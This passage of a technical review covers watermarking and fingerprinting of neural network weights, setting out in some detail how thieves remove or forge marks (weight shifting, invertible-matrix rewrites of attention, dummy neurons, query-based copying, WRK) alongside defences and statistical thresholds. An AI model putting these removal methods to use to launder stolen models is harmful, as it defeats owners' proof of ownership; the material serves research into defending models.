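| Small digit classifier | 8 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | −0.5 points |
| Convolutional network | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | −0.5 points |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 points |

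Kurian and colleagues expect the method to work for other architectures because it changes the training and not the chip, but they tested only convolutional and fully connected networks. They measured leakage with a statistical score of how clearly recordings with a fixed input differ from recordings with random inputs, where anything above 4.5 counts as a leak. With two versions per layer, the peak score in the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101. The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so an attacker would need nearly ten times as many to reach the same score. This protection makes inference 3.4 times slower.

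With eight versions, trained to differ much more strongly, most of the second layer scored below 4.5. But that test used 20,000 recordings, and a score of 4.5 would rise to about 10 with 100,000. The first layer still peaked at 42. Kurian and colleagues attribute this to leakage from the input, which their defence does not protect.

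## Removing a watermark by changing the model's weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can edit them to make the owner's watermark unreadable. One approach is to change the weights slightly, in the hope of damaging the watermark more than the model's performance. This can be tried on any class of model, but it often leaves the watermark intact. Another approach is to rewrite the weights in a way that keeps every output the same. This can remove many white-box watermarks, but the attacker has to work out how to do it for each kind of layer, and an owner who kept the original model can often undo the changes.

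### How a mark gets into the weights

In the scheme by Uchida and colleagues, the owner averages the filters of one convolutional layer, lays the result out as a vector $w$ and multiplies it by a secret random matrix $X$. Each entry of $Xw$ stands for one bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Training then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{mark}}$$

where $L_{\text{mark}}$ is the cross-entropy between the owner's bits and the entries of $Xw$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The number λ sets how hard training pushes for the mark. A layer has many more weights than the mark has bits, so training can usually satisfy both terms. Other white-box schemes read their bits from the signs of the scale factors in normalisation layers, or from the average activations that chosen inputs produce.

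A trigger-set mark usually needs no extra loss term, because the owner can add the triggers to the training data. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds of trigger, including abstract pictures with random labels, ordinary photographs with a white square over one part, and adversarial examples computed from the model itself. The network can store the associations between triggers and labels in any of its weights, whereas a white-box mark is stored in particular weights that the owner's program reads in a particular order.

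### Disturbing the weights

Fine-tuning continues training on ordinary data without the loss term that embeds the watermark. It often fails to remove a white-box watermark, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose $w$ has 576 entries, the entries of $X$ are random with standard deviation 1, and training has given each entry of $Xw$ the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 2. If fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.01 in directions unrelated to $X$, an entry of $Xw$ typically changes by $0.01\times\sqrt{576}=0.24$. A bit flips only if its entry changes by at least 2, so nearly all bits survive.

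Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, makes similarly small changes that are unrelated to the watermark. Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, which contribute least to $Xw$. An attacker can prune more weights or round more coarsely, but the model's accuracy tends to collapse before the watermark is removed.

Trigger-set marks survive gentle fine-tuning because the attacker's data do not include the triggers, so training never directly corrects their wrong labels. Larger changes to the weights can still remove the mark. Pruning can also be more selective here, because neurons that are inactive on ordinary images may serve mainly to recognise triggers. The fine-pruning attack removes such neurons, then briefly retrains the model to restore its accuracy. Rounding the weights changes a trigger's label, like any other prediction, only if the top two scores are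 close.

In an overwriting attack, the attacker embeds a new watermark using the owner's method. If the watermark is a trigger set, the model can learn the attacker's triggers and keep the owner's. Embedding a new white-box watermark may change the same weights that hold the owner's, and a large enough change destroys the original bits.

None of these attacks depends on a particular architecture. An attacker can round the weights of any trained network, set some to zero, or fine-tune them using the gradient of a loss. Fine-tuning does require suitable data, and overwriting a white-box watermark works best if the attacker knows which layer holds it.

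### Eleven marks on image classifiers

Before 2021, the inventors of most schemes had tested them against only a few attacks. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes, which they sorted into four groups, against a much larger set. Only the parameter-encoding schemes are white-box. Model-independent schemes use triggers the owner can choose in advance, while model-dependent schemes compute them from a trained model. In an active scheme, the service gives wrong labels to a small share of a customer's queries, which then serve as triggers if the customer trains a copy. The attacks filtered the inputs, modified the stolen model or trained a new one from its answers.

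The attacks targeted a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An attack succeeded if it brought the watermark below the detection threshold and lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. Most of the original papers gave no threshold, so Lukas and colleagues derived one for each scheme from 20 to 30 unmarked models. Attackers who modified the model had a third of the training data.

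None of the eleven watermarking schemes was robust. Modifying the model removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet, although the active mark had already disappeared when the attacker made the copy to be modified. No single attack removed all eleven marks on ImageNet, but a combined attack removed them all on both datasets. It involved retraining a copy from a pretrained network with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain.

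Two of the modification attacks had nearly opposite results. The first, regularisation, drives the weights far from their original values and then fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy. It removed five trigger-type marks on CIFAR-10, but none of the three white-box marks on either dataset. Weight shifting, which Lukas and colleagues designed themselves, removed all three white-box marks on both. It subtracts a multiple of the average filter from every filter $W_i$ and adds a little noise:

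$$W_i' = W_i-\lambda_1\overline{W}-\lambda_2A$$

Ignoring the noise term $A$, the new average is $(1-\lambda_1)\overline{W}$. It is zero at $\lambda_1=1$ and changes sign above that, which flips every bit of Uchida's watermark. The filters differ from one another much more than their average differs from zero, so a short round of fine-tuning can repair the damage to accuracy.

Weight shifting exploits the owner's averaging step and depends little on convolution. An owner who averaged the rows of a transformer's weight matrix would presumably be vulnerable too. However, the study covers only convolutional image classifiers, and its results differed even between its two datasets. Marks were generally harder to remove on ImageNet, where attacks reduced accuracy more.

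### A transformer and a segmentation network

In *WaterMAS*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024) tested their own white-box mark on a wider range of models, including Swin-T, a vision transformer, and DeepLabV3, which labels every pixel of a street scene. Their method writes the pixel values of a small picture into 3,072 weights at secret positions throughout the network and freezes those weights. Training then adjusts only the other weights. It minimises the usual loss and is also meant to make the loss rise steeply if anyone changes the frozen weights, so that damaging the mark damages the model.

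The attacks were random noise, fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. De Sousa Trias and colleagues could still retrieve the mark in every case, even when the model no longer worked. The table gives the models' error rates as percentages. For DeepLabV3, the error is the share of the combined predicted and true regions where the two do not overlap.

| Model | Before attack | 25 epochs of fine-tuning | Half the neurons pruned | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
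|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 83.9 |
| ResNet18 | 13.6 | 11.1 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 36.6 |
| MobileNetV3 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 44.5 | 26.6 | 35.9 |
| Swin-T | 21.2 | 20.6 | 30.0 | 21.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepLabV3 | 29.9 | 27.2 | 97.4 | 30.1 | 73.2 |

The transformer doesn't stand out from the other models. Fine-tuning and 8-bit rounding hardly affected any of them, but pruning half the neurons ruined DeepLabV3 while leaving ResNet18 almost unharmed. So although the same code runs on every architecture, how heavily an attacker can prune or round varies a good deal between them.

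These results are less conclusive than a count of wrong bits would be. The method tests only whether the picture is present, and a picture can remain recognisable after losing most of its pixels. The owner can decide whether it is present by eye or from the correlation between the extracted and original pictures.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues also considered a thief who had learned the secret positions of the marked weights. Altering those 3,072 weights destroyed the mark in every model, but raised Swin-T's error by 36.6 points, MobileNetV3's by 10.2 and VGG16's by only 1.4. VGG16's mark was evidently protected mainly by the secrecy of the positions.

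### Hashed filters against overwriting and forging

An attacker may also leave the weights alone and forge a claim to them. Uchida's scheme makes this easy, because anyone who knows $w$ can invent a matrix that extracts any message. For example, a row equal to $w$ itself always gives a 1, since $w\cdot w$ is positive, and a row equal to $-w$ always gives a 0. A less conspicuous matrix takes a little training. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, forged marks this way on ResNet-18 and extracted 100% of the bits they had made up. (A timestamped commitment would expose such a claim as late, provided the real owner had made one earlier.)

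NeuralMark, a defence by Yao and colleagues, uses a cryptographic hash function to compute the watermark from the secret matrix. A forger who adjusts the matrix to fit the weights therefore also unpredictably changes the message it has to extract. Forged marks matched only about 49% of the bits, roughly what guessing would achieve. NeuralMark requires a match on at least 226 of 256 bits, which a random forgery has less than a one in $10^{37}$ chance of reaching.

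The hashed message also determines which weights carry the mark. The owner repeats the hash's ones and zeros along the layer's weights, keeps the weights that line up with a one, and then does the same with the weights that remain. After four rounds, about a sixteenth of the weights are left. An attacker with a different key also selects about a sixteenth, but this should include only about one in sixteen of the owner's weights, so overwriting misses most of them.

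Yao and colleagues tested overwriting by fine-tuning marked ResNet-18 models on a new dataset while embedding a rival mark in the same layer. When they moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and gave the rival mark 1,000 times the original strength, only 54% of the bits in a Uchida-type mark remained correct, while NeuralMark kept all of its bits. Weaker attacks did much less damage. When they moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a scheme that adds noise to the weights and takes a majority vote kept 98% of its bits at equal strength, 94% at 100 times and 57% at 1,000 times. The model's accuracy fell by only about two points over that range, so an attacker can overwrite very strongly without losing much accuracy.

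A high enough learning rate destroyed the NeuralMark watermark. At a rate of 0.1, the share of correct bits fell to 61%, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 71% at a rate of 0.005 to 52%.

Yao and colleagues embedded their mark in 13 architectures, including vision transformers and two sizes of the language model GPT-2, with little effect on performance. However, their main attack results come from AlexNet and ResNet-18, and embedding a mark in a transformer is only weak evidence that the mark would survive an attack there. The filter also picks weights by their position in the layer, which leaves it vulnerable to an attacker who rearranges them.

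### Rewriting the weights without changing the function

An attacker can reorder a layer's neurons, and the next layer's incoming weights to match, without changing what the network computes. Lukas and colleagues found that this removed DeepSigns, which reads its bits from activations in a fixed order, but none of the other ten watermarks. Uchida's watermark is read from weights averaged across a layer's filters, so reordering those filters does not affect it. Reordering the previous layer should scramble it, however, because that changes the order of each filter's input channels.

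De Sousa Trias and colleagues describe another attack, on a scheme that stores its bits in the signs of important weights. The attacker multiplies a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by −1, which flips their signs without changing the network's output. This works only if nothing between the two layers treats positive and negative numbers differently. With a ReLU between them, a neuron that used to receive 2 and pass on 2 would receive −2 and pass on 0.

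Attention offers exactly the gap that this attack needs. Each head computes queries $Q=xW_Q$ and keys $K=xW_K$ from the token vectors, and uses them only in the product $QK^\top$. For any invertible matrix $P$, the attacker can replace $Q$ by $QP$ and $K$ by $KP^{-\top}$, because

$$(QP)(KP^{-\top})^\top=QPP^{-1}K^\top=QK^\top$$

In practice this means storing $W_QP$ and $W_KP^{-\top}$. Suppose the owner reads a four-bit mark from the signs of

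$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2\\0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

row by row, which gives 1011. The attacker chooses $P$ to flip the sign of the first column and leave the second alone. The signs of the new matrix give 0001, so two of the four bits are wrong. Now take a token whose query was (0.6, 0.4) and another whose key was (0.7, 0.4). They become (−0.6, 0.4) and (−0.7, 0.4), and their product is 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58 both before and after.

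An attacker who flips half the columns at random leaves about half the watermark's bits correct, which is no better than chance. Flipping every column would be a mistake, because all the bits would be wrong and the owner would recognise the inverted watermark.

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which limits the choice of $P$. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. If that distance corresponds to a quarter turn, the score in the example above becomes 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04. The attacker's sign flip turns it into −0.04, which changes the model's behaviour.

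According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), $P$ must now consist of separate 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates and scales one pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves the attacker 128 numbers to choose instead of 16,384. But the attacker can still rotate a random selection of pairs by a half turn, which flips both signs in each pair and spoils the mark almost as thoroughly as before. Rotary encoding protects only marks that rotation and scaling leave intact, such as the ratio between the lengths of two rows within a pair.

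Rotary encoding acts on queries and keys, so it doesn't protect the value matrix $W_V$ or the output matrix $W_O$. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) describes an attack that inserts an invertible matrix $C$ into one of these and its inverse into the other. The two cancel because only a weighted average is applied between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the head's output doesn't change. Any invertible $C$ works, so the attacker can change $W_V$ almost arbitrarily.

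These changes can cover the whole model. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) gives formulas that reorder the embedding dimensions throughout a transformer, reorder the neurons in its feed-forward networks, rescale its layers and insert invertible matrices into attention, with compensating changes elsewhere. The details depend on the architecture, since normalising the queries and keys, for instance, restricts the choice of $P$. An attacker needs to work out the changes only once for each architecture and can then apply them without data or training.

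An owner can also store a watermark in changes to the weights that don't affect the model's outputs. Eight neurons can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so their order can store about 15 bits. *Watermarking across Modalities* proposes such marks and points out that a thief who reapplies one type of change leaves the marks stored in the other types. But since none of these changes affects the outputs, a thief who knows the method can reapply them all.

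### Dummy neurons and the attempt to undo them

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* describes an attack that also changes the size of the layers. The attacker adds dummy neurons, which have no combined effect on the output. The simplest kind has outgoing weights of zero, which makes it easy to spot. Groups of neurons with identical incoming weights whose outgoing weights cancel (such as 5, −2 and −3) are less obvious. The attacker can also split a real neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weight, such as 6 into 2 and 4. The attacker then reorders and rescales the neurons to hide the additions.

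Adding neurons changes the layer's size, which stops most verification programs from working. Yan and colleagues therefore added a repair step in which the owner deletes the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes match. Eight of the nine white-box schemes they tested still failed, in most cases after the attacker had added less than 5% more neurons. The exception, which stored its mark in the pattern of pruned connections, still worked once the sizes matched. The attack did not change the models' performance.

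Those tests covered image classifiers (Wide ResNet, Inception-v3 and small ResNets), the image generator DCGAN, and a captioning system that combined ResNet-50 with a recurrent network, but no transformers.

In March 2026, Jiang, Yu and colleagues replied with a recovery method called CANON in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*. Dummy neurons have to cancel or add up exactly, which makes them detectable. CANON feeds the model a set of test inputs and looks for groups of neurons whose activations stay proportional to one another. It adds up each group's outgoing weights, with the right scaling, for every later layer that uses them. If the total is close to zero in all of those layers, it deletes the group. Otherwise, it merges the group into one neuron. It also keeps the order of channels consistent where branches of the network join.

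Jiang and colleagues tested the same nine schemes on ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet, using handwritten digits, and repeated the ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-100. They report full recovery in every run, usually in well under a minute. But this depends heavily on a final step, in which the owner matches the repaired neurons to those of a clean copy of the original model. The table shows the share of correct bits for four of the schemes on ResNet-18, after an attack that added 20% more neurons with zero weights and then reordered and rescaled channels.

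| Scheme | Before attack | After attack | Repaired, without matching | Repaired and matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 100% | 57% | 58% | 100% |
| DeepSigns | 100% | 55% | 48% | 100% |
| Lottery | 100% | 55% | 48% | 100% |
| RIGA | 98% | 45% | 98% | 98% |

Deleting the dummy neurons restores the layer's size but not the order of its neurons, and only RIGA could be read without the matching step. When Jiang and colleagues left out the deliberate reordering and rescaling, Uchida's mark and DeepSigns could be recovered in full without a reference copy after this kind of attack, but recovery stayed below 60% after neuron splitting.

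An owner would normally have kept the original model, so needing it is not much of a burden. Yan and colleagues had themselves found that a defender with the original could recover the marks. But if every neuron in the marked layers of a suspect model exactly matches one in the owner's copy, as happened in these tests, that match is already very strong evidence of copying, and the watermark mainly helps to show whose model came first.

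The attacks were also limited to ones that preserve the model's function exactly. A thief could add dummy neurons and then fine-tune the model, which would disturb the exact proportions that CANON looks for. It is unclear how much fine-tuning CANON could tolerate.

CANON does not rewrite across attention or layer normalisation, so neither the attack nor the reply provides direct evidence about transformers. The arithmetic suggests that both should carry over to the feed-forward networks inside transformers. Two neurons with the same incoming weights have the same activation whatever the activation function, so splitting works with GELU as well as with ReLU. The same holds for the hidden layers of a graph network, because message passing mixes nodes but does not reorder their features.

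Where an attacker can add dummy units will depend on the model's normalisation. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional classifiers, treats each channel separately, so extra channels don't affect how the others are normalised. Layer normalisation in a transformer averages over the whole token vector, and group normalisation, common in diffusion models, averages over blocks of channels. In both cases, extra entries would shift the averages and change the output unless the attacker found a way to compensate.

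In an attention head, a thief can multiply $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $P$, which mixes all its columns, so the owner can't match neurons by looking for proportional weights. An owner who has the original weights can still undo the change by solving $W_Q'=W_QP$ for $P$. With token vectors of length 4,096 and a head of 128 dimensions, this gives 524,288 equations in 16,384 unknowns, which only a copy should closely satisfy. If the thief has also reordered the embedding dimensions, the owner has to find that order first.

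### Fingerprints of language models

An owner who never embedded a mark can still look for a fingerprint, which is a property that the weights already have and that unrelated models are unlikely to share. (Developers also use the word for secret prompts with fixed replies, which are trigger sets under another name and face the same attacks.) A fingerprint that compares weights entry by entry fails as soon as the thief reorders neurons or inserts invertible matrices. *Ghost in the Transformer* instead uses products of matrices. Since

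$$(W_VC)(C^{-1}W_O)=W_VW_O$$

the product doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of $C$. Its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, also remain the same when the thief reorders the embedding dimensions.

A thief can rescale a transformer's weights to change the singular values of $W_VW_O$ without changing the model's answers. Before attention, the transformer multiplies each entry of the normalised token vector by a stored gain. The thief can double one gain and halve the matching rows of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The owner can cancel the effect on the singular values by multiplying the gains back into $W_V$ before computing the product.

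Fine-tuning and merging change the product, but they can change the fingerprint only to a limited extent. If they change a matrix $M$ by $E$, no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of $E$. Light fine-tuning makes $E$ small. Merging usually averages the weights of models fine-tuned from the same original, so the result also tends to stay close to that original. Removing the fingerprint would then take heavy retraining, which requires the data and computing that the thief stole the model to avoid needing.

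As with trigger sets, a match counts as evidence only if independently trained models do not match. Two companies may train transformers of the same size on much the same public text, and the algebra does not rule out similar singular values in the two models. Owners would have to measure how much the values differ between such models before setting a threshold.

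## Whether a watermark survives when the model is copied

An attacker who copies a model through queries never holds the owner's weights, so there is nothing to prune, round or rearrange. The surrogate has weights of its own, and a white-box mark stays behind in the victim. A black-box mark has a better chance, because it consists of answers, and answers are what the attacker collects. It often disappears all the same, and extraction then works as a removal attack even if the attacker never suspected a mark. (The attack that beat all eleven schemes in the 2021 comparison by Lukas and colleagues was of this kind.)

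Newer schemes are designed to make the watermark part of what a copy has to learn. They have had some success, including in two tests of copying between convolutional networks and vision transformers, but how successful they are depends on how survival is defined.

### Why copies forget the triggers

The attacker trains the surrogate only on the query set, and *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues) points out that this set usually doesn't include the triggers. Their absence can't fully explain why a watermark is lost in copying. The surrogate hasn't seen the test photographs either, but it gets many of them right because they share features with the queries.

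A linear model makes the difference clear. Suppose the victim computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+5x_2$$

where $x_1$ measures something found in ordinary inputs and $x_2$ something found only in triggers. The attacker sends (1, 0) and (3, 0) and gets 2 and 6. These answers fix the first coefficient and carry no information about the second, so the surrogate's answer to the trigger (0, 1) depends on whatever weights it started with. Now suppose ordinary inputs contain both features. The queries (2, 1) and (1, 3) return 9 and 17, which determine both coefficients, and the surrogate will answer 7 to the trigger (1, 1) without ever having seen it.

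A trigger is evidence of copying only if independent models give it a different label from the owner's, so the owner has to choose a label that the task would not suggest. If this exception depends on features that no ordinary picture has, it is easy to add but also easy to lose when the model is copied. Building it from ordinary features makes it harder to lose, but requires changing how the victim model handles ordinary pictures.

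Real networks behave much like the linear model. *DeepTracer* found that abstract-art triggers activated different neurons from ordinary pictures in a small convolutional network. It then used Knockoff Nets to copy several marked CIFAR-10 classifiers from the victim's probabilities. Marks made with stamped words, small blocks of altered pixels or abstract art each succeeded at least 99% of the time on the victim. On the copies, the rate fell to 8% for the stamped words and 9% for the altered pixels, about the same as on unmarked models. The rate for abstract art was still 44%, so copying doesn't always remove a mark completely.

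The attacker may not need real pictures. In *IPRemover*, Zong, Chow and colleagues (2024) reconstructed all their training data from the victim model, and report that the resulting models defeated leading watermarks and fingerprints.

### Tying the mark to the task

Making triggers and ordinary inputs share internal features is usually called entanglement. Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE, 2021) adds a loss term that pulls their representations together, while MEA-Defender (2024) builds each trigger from ordinary samples of two classes. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, measure entanglement by averaging the representations of the triggers and of ordinary data at each layer and taking the cosine similarity of the two averages. They use the lowest value across the layers as the score, reasoning that one layer separating the two groups is enough to break the link.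 In their tests, watermarks with higher scores survived copying better, and survival dropped sharply below a score of about 0.3.

The watermarking schemes EWE and MEA-Defender both kept success rates above 99% on copies of marked ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. The copies were made with 25,000 queries and had the same architecture as the originals. A third scheme, which relabels a few ordinary pictures and pushes them away from the decision boundary, fell to 10%, or one match among its ten triggers.

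Entanglement lowers accuracy. In these tests, an unmarked model reached 93.6%, compared with 92.0% for EWE and 85.9% for MEA-Defender. Zhu and colleagues argue that accuracy on ordinary pictures understates the harm, because robust marks distort the decision boundary around the triggers and leave shortcuts that an attacker can exploit to make the model misclassify other inputs. Their alternative uses hard but correctly labelled synthetic pictures as triggers, so that the model does not learn false labels.

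Results for older schemes also depend on who reimplements them. In the DeepTracer comparison, EWE scored 13% on a copied CIFAR-10 model, but it had scored only 19% on the victim model. The low victim score suggests that the embedding failed, so the run provides little evidence about whether EWE survives copying.

DeepTracer extends entanglement. The model's owner shrinks pictures from four classes and tiles them into a mosaic. A clustering step picks four classes that are spread across the task's features, and the target label is the one to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for these mosaics. During training, extra loss terms pull every sample towards the centre of its labelled class and away from the other centres. The owner then runs a trial extraction and keeps 2,000 mosaics that produce the target label on both the original model and the extracted copy, but not on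 an unmarked model.

The table gives the results against Knockoff Nets. (Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes.)

| Task and victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy trained on probabilities: accuracy / mark | Copy trained on labels: accuracy / mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 91.5% | 87.2% / 100% | 64.6% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like network | 85.6% | 75.9% / 98.8% | 67.0% / 74.7% |
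| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 50.7% | 31.4% / 100% | 34.2% / 100% |

The watermark also survived a second round of copying. The attacker copied the CIFAR-10 victim model into a ResNet18, then copied the ResNet18 into an AlexNet using only labels. The AlexNet still matched 89% of the triggers, and its accuracy was 71%.

Some other high scores deserve less trust. All of DeepTracer's triggers share one target label, so a broken copy that gave this label to every input would score 100%. In one attack on CIFAR-100, the copy was 5% accurate and matched 76% of the triggers. *ComMark* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose triggers are pictures with the fine detail compressed away, reports a 100% success rate on a copied traffic-sign classifier that was under 5% accurate. In both cases the mark may have survived, or the copy may simply give nearly everything the same label. Counting how often the copy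 gives the target label to ordinary pictures would show which. ComMark's result on CIFAR-10 is much better evidence that the mark survived, because that copy was 72% accurate and matched 99% of the triggers.

### When the copy has another architecture

The DeepTracer experiments test this question in the most detail. The victim was the VGG-like CIFAR-10 classifier, which had an accuracy of 85.7%, and the attacker used its probabilities to train surrogates of several designs. In the last three rows, the attacker also used different query images. TinyImageNet and COCO are collections of varied photographs.

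| Surrogate | Queries from | Copy's accuracy | Watermark success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like (same as victim) | CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 58.5% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 51.7% |
| DenseNet161 | CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| ResNet34 | COCO | 76.4% | 98.6% |
| DenseNet161 | TinyImageNet | 79.0% | 99.7% |

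With CIFAR-10 queries, all five copies were about equally accurate, but the watermark weakened as the copy's architecture became deeper and less like the victim's. The choice of queries had a larger effect than the architecture. The DenseNet161 copy kept 42% of the watermark when the attacker used CIFAR-10 and almost all of it when the attacker used TinyImageNet.

Pictures from the victim's own task probably pass on less of the mark because the victim is very confident about them, so its probabilities reveal little beyond the label. An unfamiliar street scene gets an uncertain answer, which reveals more about how the victim weighs mixtures of features, like those in a mosaic of four classes. The rehearsal copy was also trained on TinyImageNet, which may have favoured triggers that survive with those queries. But this filtering can't explain much of the gap, because it raised the success rate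 only from 94.6% to 98.8% in a separate test.

Two further experiments tested copying between model classes, on ImageNet with COCO queries. A vision transformer that copied DenseNet161 matched 72% of the triggers, and a ResNet50 that copied a vision transformer matched 82%. When a small ResNet copied large convolutional victims under similar conditions, the rate was above 99%. The mark therefore weakened between classes but did not disappear. However, the two copies were only 24% and 30% accurate, while their victims reached 64% and 76%. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would give 0.1%, but the copies were still too inaccurate for a thief to sell. A test with pretrained surrogates and good copies would be more informative. The mark might survive better, because a better copy reproduces more of the victim's behaviour, or worse, because pretrained features may make the surrogate classify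 the mosaic triggers differently.

The same approach worked on a text classifier built on GPT-2, where the copy matched 82% of the triggers, and on a speech recogniser, where it matched 86%. These results show that the method works on other kinds of data, but the experiments did not test a change of architecture.

### How many matches point to theft

A success rate of 42% looks like a badly damaged watermark, but it can still be overwhelming evidence. Take 100 triggers and ten equally likely classes. An unrelated model matches each trigger with probability 0.1, so the expected number of matches is

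$$100\times0.1=10$$

and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9}=3$$

A copy that keeps 40 matches is ten standard deviations above chance, and the probability of 40 or more accidental matches is about $3\times10^{-15}$. Removing more than half the watermark therefore makes the attacker no safer in court. A removal attack succeeds only when it reduces the number of matches to the range seen in independently trained models.

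That range may differ from the calculated one. If independent models match 30% of the triggers, the expected number is 30 out of 100, the standard deviation is 4.6, and about one innocent model in 50 will reach 40 matches. Independent models can match this often when the chosen label suits the picture, or when a trigger contains a feature that networks generally associate with that label. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, unmarked models matched EWE's triggers 17.5% of the time.

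The triggers may also not be independent. If 100 triggers are nearly identical pictures with the same target label, an innocent model will probably give them all the same answer, so it matches either none or all of them. The average number of matches over many models is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to 30, and one innocent model in ten matches all 100.

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered a version of this problem in *ChainMarks*. Their triggers look like random noise. The owner computes each one by hashing the one before, starting from a secret key, and takes the target labels from the digits of a digital signature. A forger can't adjust such triggers to suit a model without breaking the chain. But a classifier doesn't spread noise evenly over its classes. When the researchers fed ten million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the model assigned 99.6%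 of them to one class and none to five others.

The threshold of 14 matches out of 100 allows for innocent models that favour one class, and its calculated false-match probability is about two in a trillion. The probability is so low because, if each label appears exactly ten times, a model that always gives the same answer matches almost exactly ten triggers. Labels taken from a random signature won't be that even. A given class appears 14 or more times in about one signature in eight, and an innocent model that favours that class would then reach the threshold. The owner can avoid this by balancing the labels or by calculating the threshold from the labels actually used.

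Choi and colleagues tested ChainMarks on ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and gave the attacker the full training set. By their criteria, the watermark survived when a surrogate was trained from scratch on the victim's answers, whether its architecture was the same or different. It failed when the surrogate began from a network pretrained in another domain, and they concede that it doesn't withstand distillation either. They count a watermark as surviving if the matches have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, which by their table takes only 12 matches out of 100. They don't give a separate success rate for the copies. The average after all their attacks was 67% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100, but many of those attacks never retrained the model from scratch. ChainMarks offers good protection against forged claims, but these results are rather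 weak evidence that noise triggers survive copying.

The safest way to set a threshold is to test many independent models, including some trained on similar data. DeepTracer does this for CIFAR-10. Success rates were at most 1% on ordinary unmarked models, 4.5% on models trained with pasted-together pictures, and under 8% on models that carried other mosaic-like marks, all well below the 20% threshold. The same threshold would be useless for the text classifier, because guessing among its four classes gives 25%.

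### Removing the mark after copying

An attacker who has a surrogate model also has its weights, and can use them to try to remove any watermark that survived the copying. Entangled watermarks resist most older removal methods because the neurons that recognise triggers are also used for ordinary inputs. Xiao and colleagues designed an attack called WRK to overcome this resistance.

WRK relies on how owners make triggers. If the owner alters an ordinary picture and gives it a new label, the decision boundary has to pass between the original and the altered version. The attacker doesn't know the alteration, but can disturb the boundary throughout that region. Using a small set of labelled pictures (5% of the training data for CIFAR-10), they make large changes to some of the pictures in a direction that increases the model's error, label these at random, and fine-tune the surrogate on them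 together with the untouched pictures. They also reset the last layer and penalise it for returning to its old weights.

The next table shows the effect on copies of ResNet-18 victims.

| Mark | Unmarked models | Copy | Copy after WRK | Change in copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.5% | 99.7% | 5.9% | −0.6 points |
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 99.2% | 4.8% | −0.8 points |

After the WRK attack, EWE's watermark is gone, since the copy matches fewer triggers than an unmarked model does. MEA-Defender's watermark may survive. With 1,000 independent triggers, an unmarked model would match about 10, give or take 3, and the attacked copy about 48. But training on random labels could raise the match rate of any model, marked or not. Running WRK on unmarked models would show whether the remaining matches come from the watermark.

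WRK's advantage over earlier methods was also smaller on copies than on victim models. An existing attack that shifts the last layer in the same way as WRK reduced both watermarks to about 5% on the copies. On the victim models, that attack left EWE at 24%, while WRK left it at 9%.

DeepTracer was tested against a more specialised attack, in which the attacker knew that the triggers were mosaics, made some from random classes and fine-tuned the copy on them with random labels. This reduced the watermark's success rate to just over 40%. The rate fell to 27% when the attacker also knew the four source classes. Both rates are well above those of unmarked models, but 27% is close to the threshold.

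Xiao and colleagues developed Class-Feature Watermark in response to their own attack, WRK. Its triggers are unaltered samples from several classes outside the task, which the owner labels as a single class. For CIFAR-10, these are 150 pictures from ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes. Because no trigger is an altered version of an ordinary picture, there is no boundary between the two for WRK to disturb. One extra loss term raises the entanglement score, and another keeps the triggers close together along the directions in which copying distorts representations most.

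Clustering also allows a different test. After removal attacks, triggers that no longer receive the target label tend to receive the same other label, so the owner counts matches with either one. With ten equally likely classes and 100 triggers, this raises the number of matches expected from an innocent model from 10 to 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The owner must also name the second label before seeing the answers, since choosing it afterwards would raise the expected number further. Xiao and colleagues argue that the second label can be predicted from the victim's internal representations.

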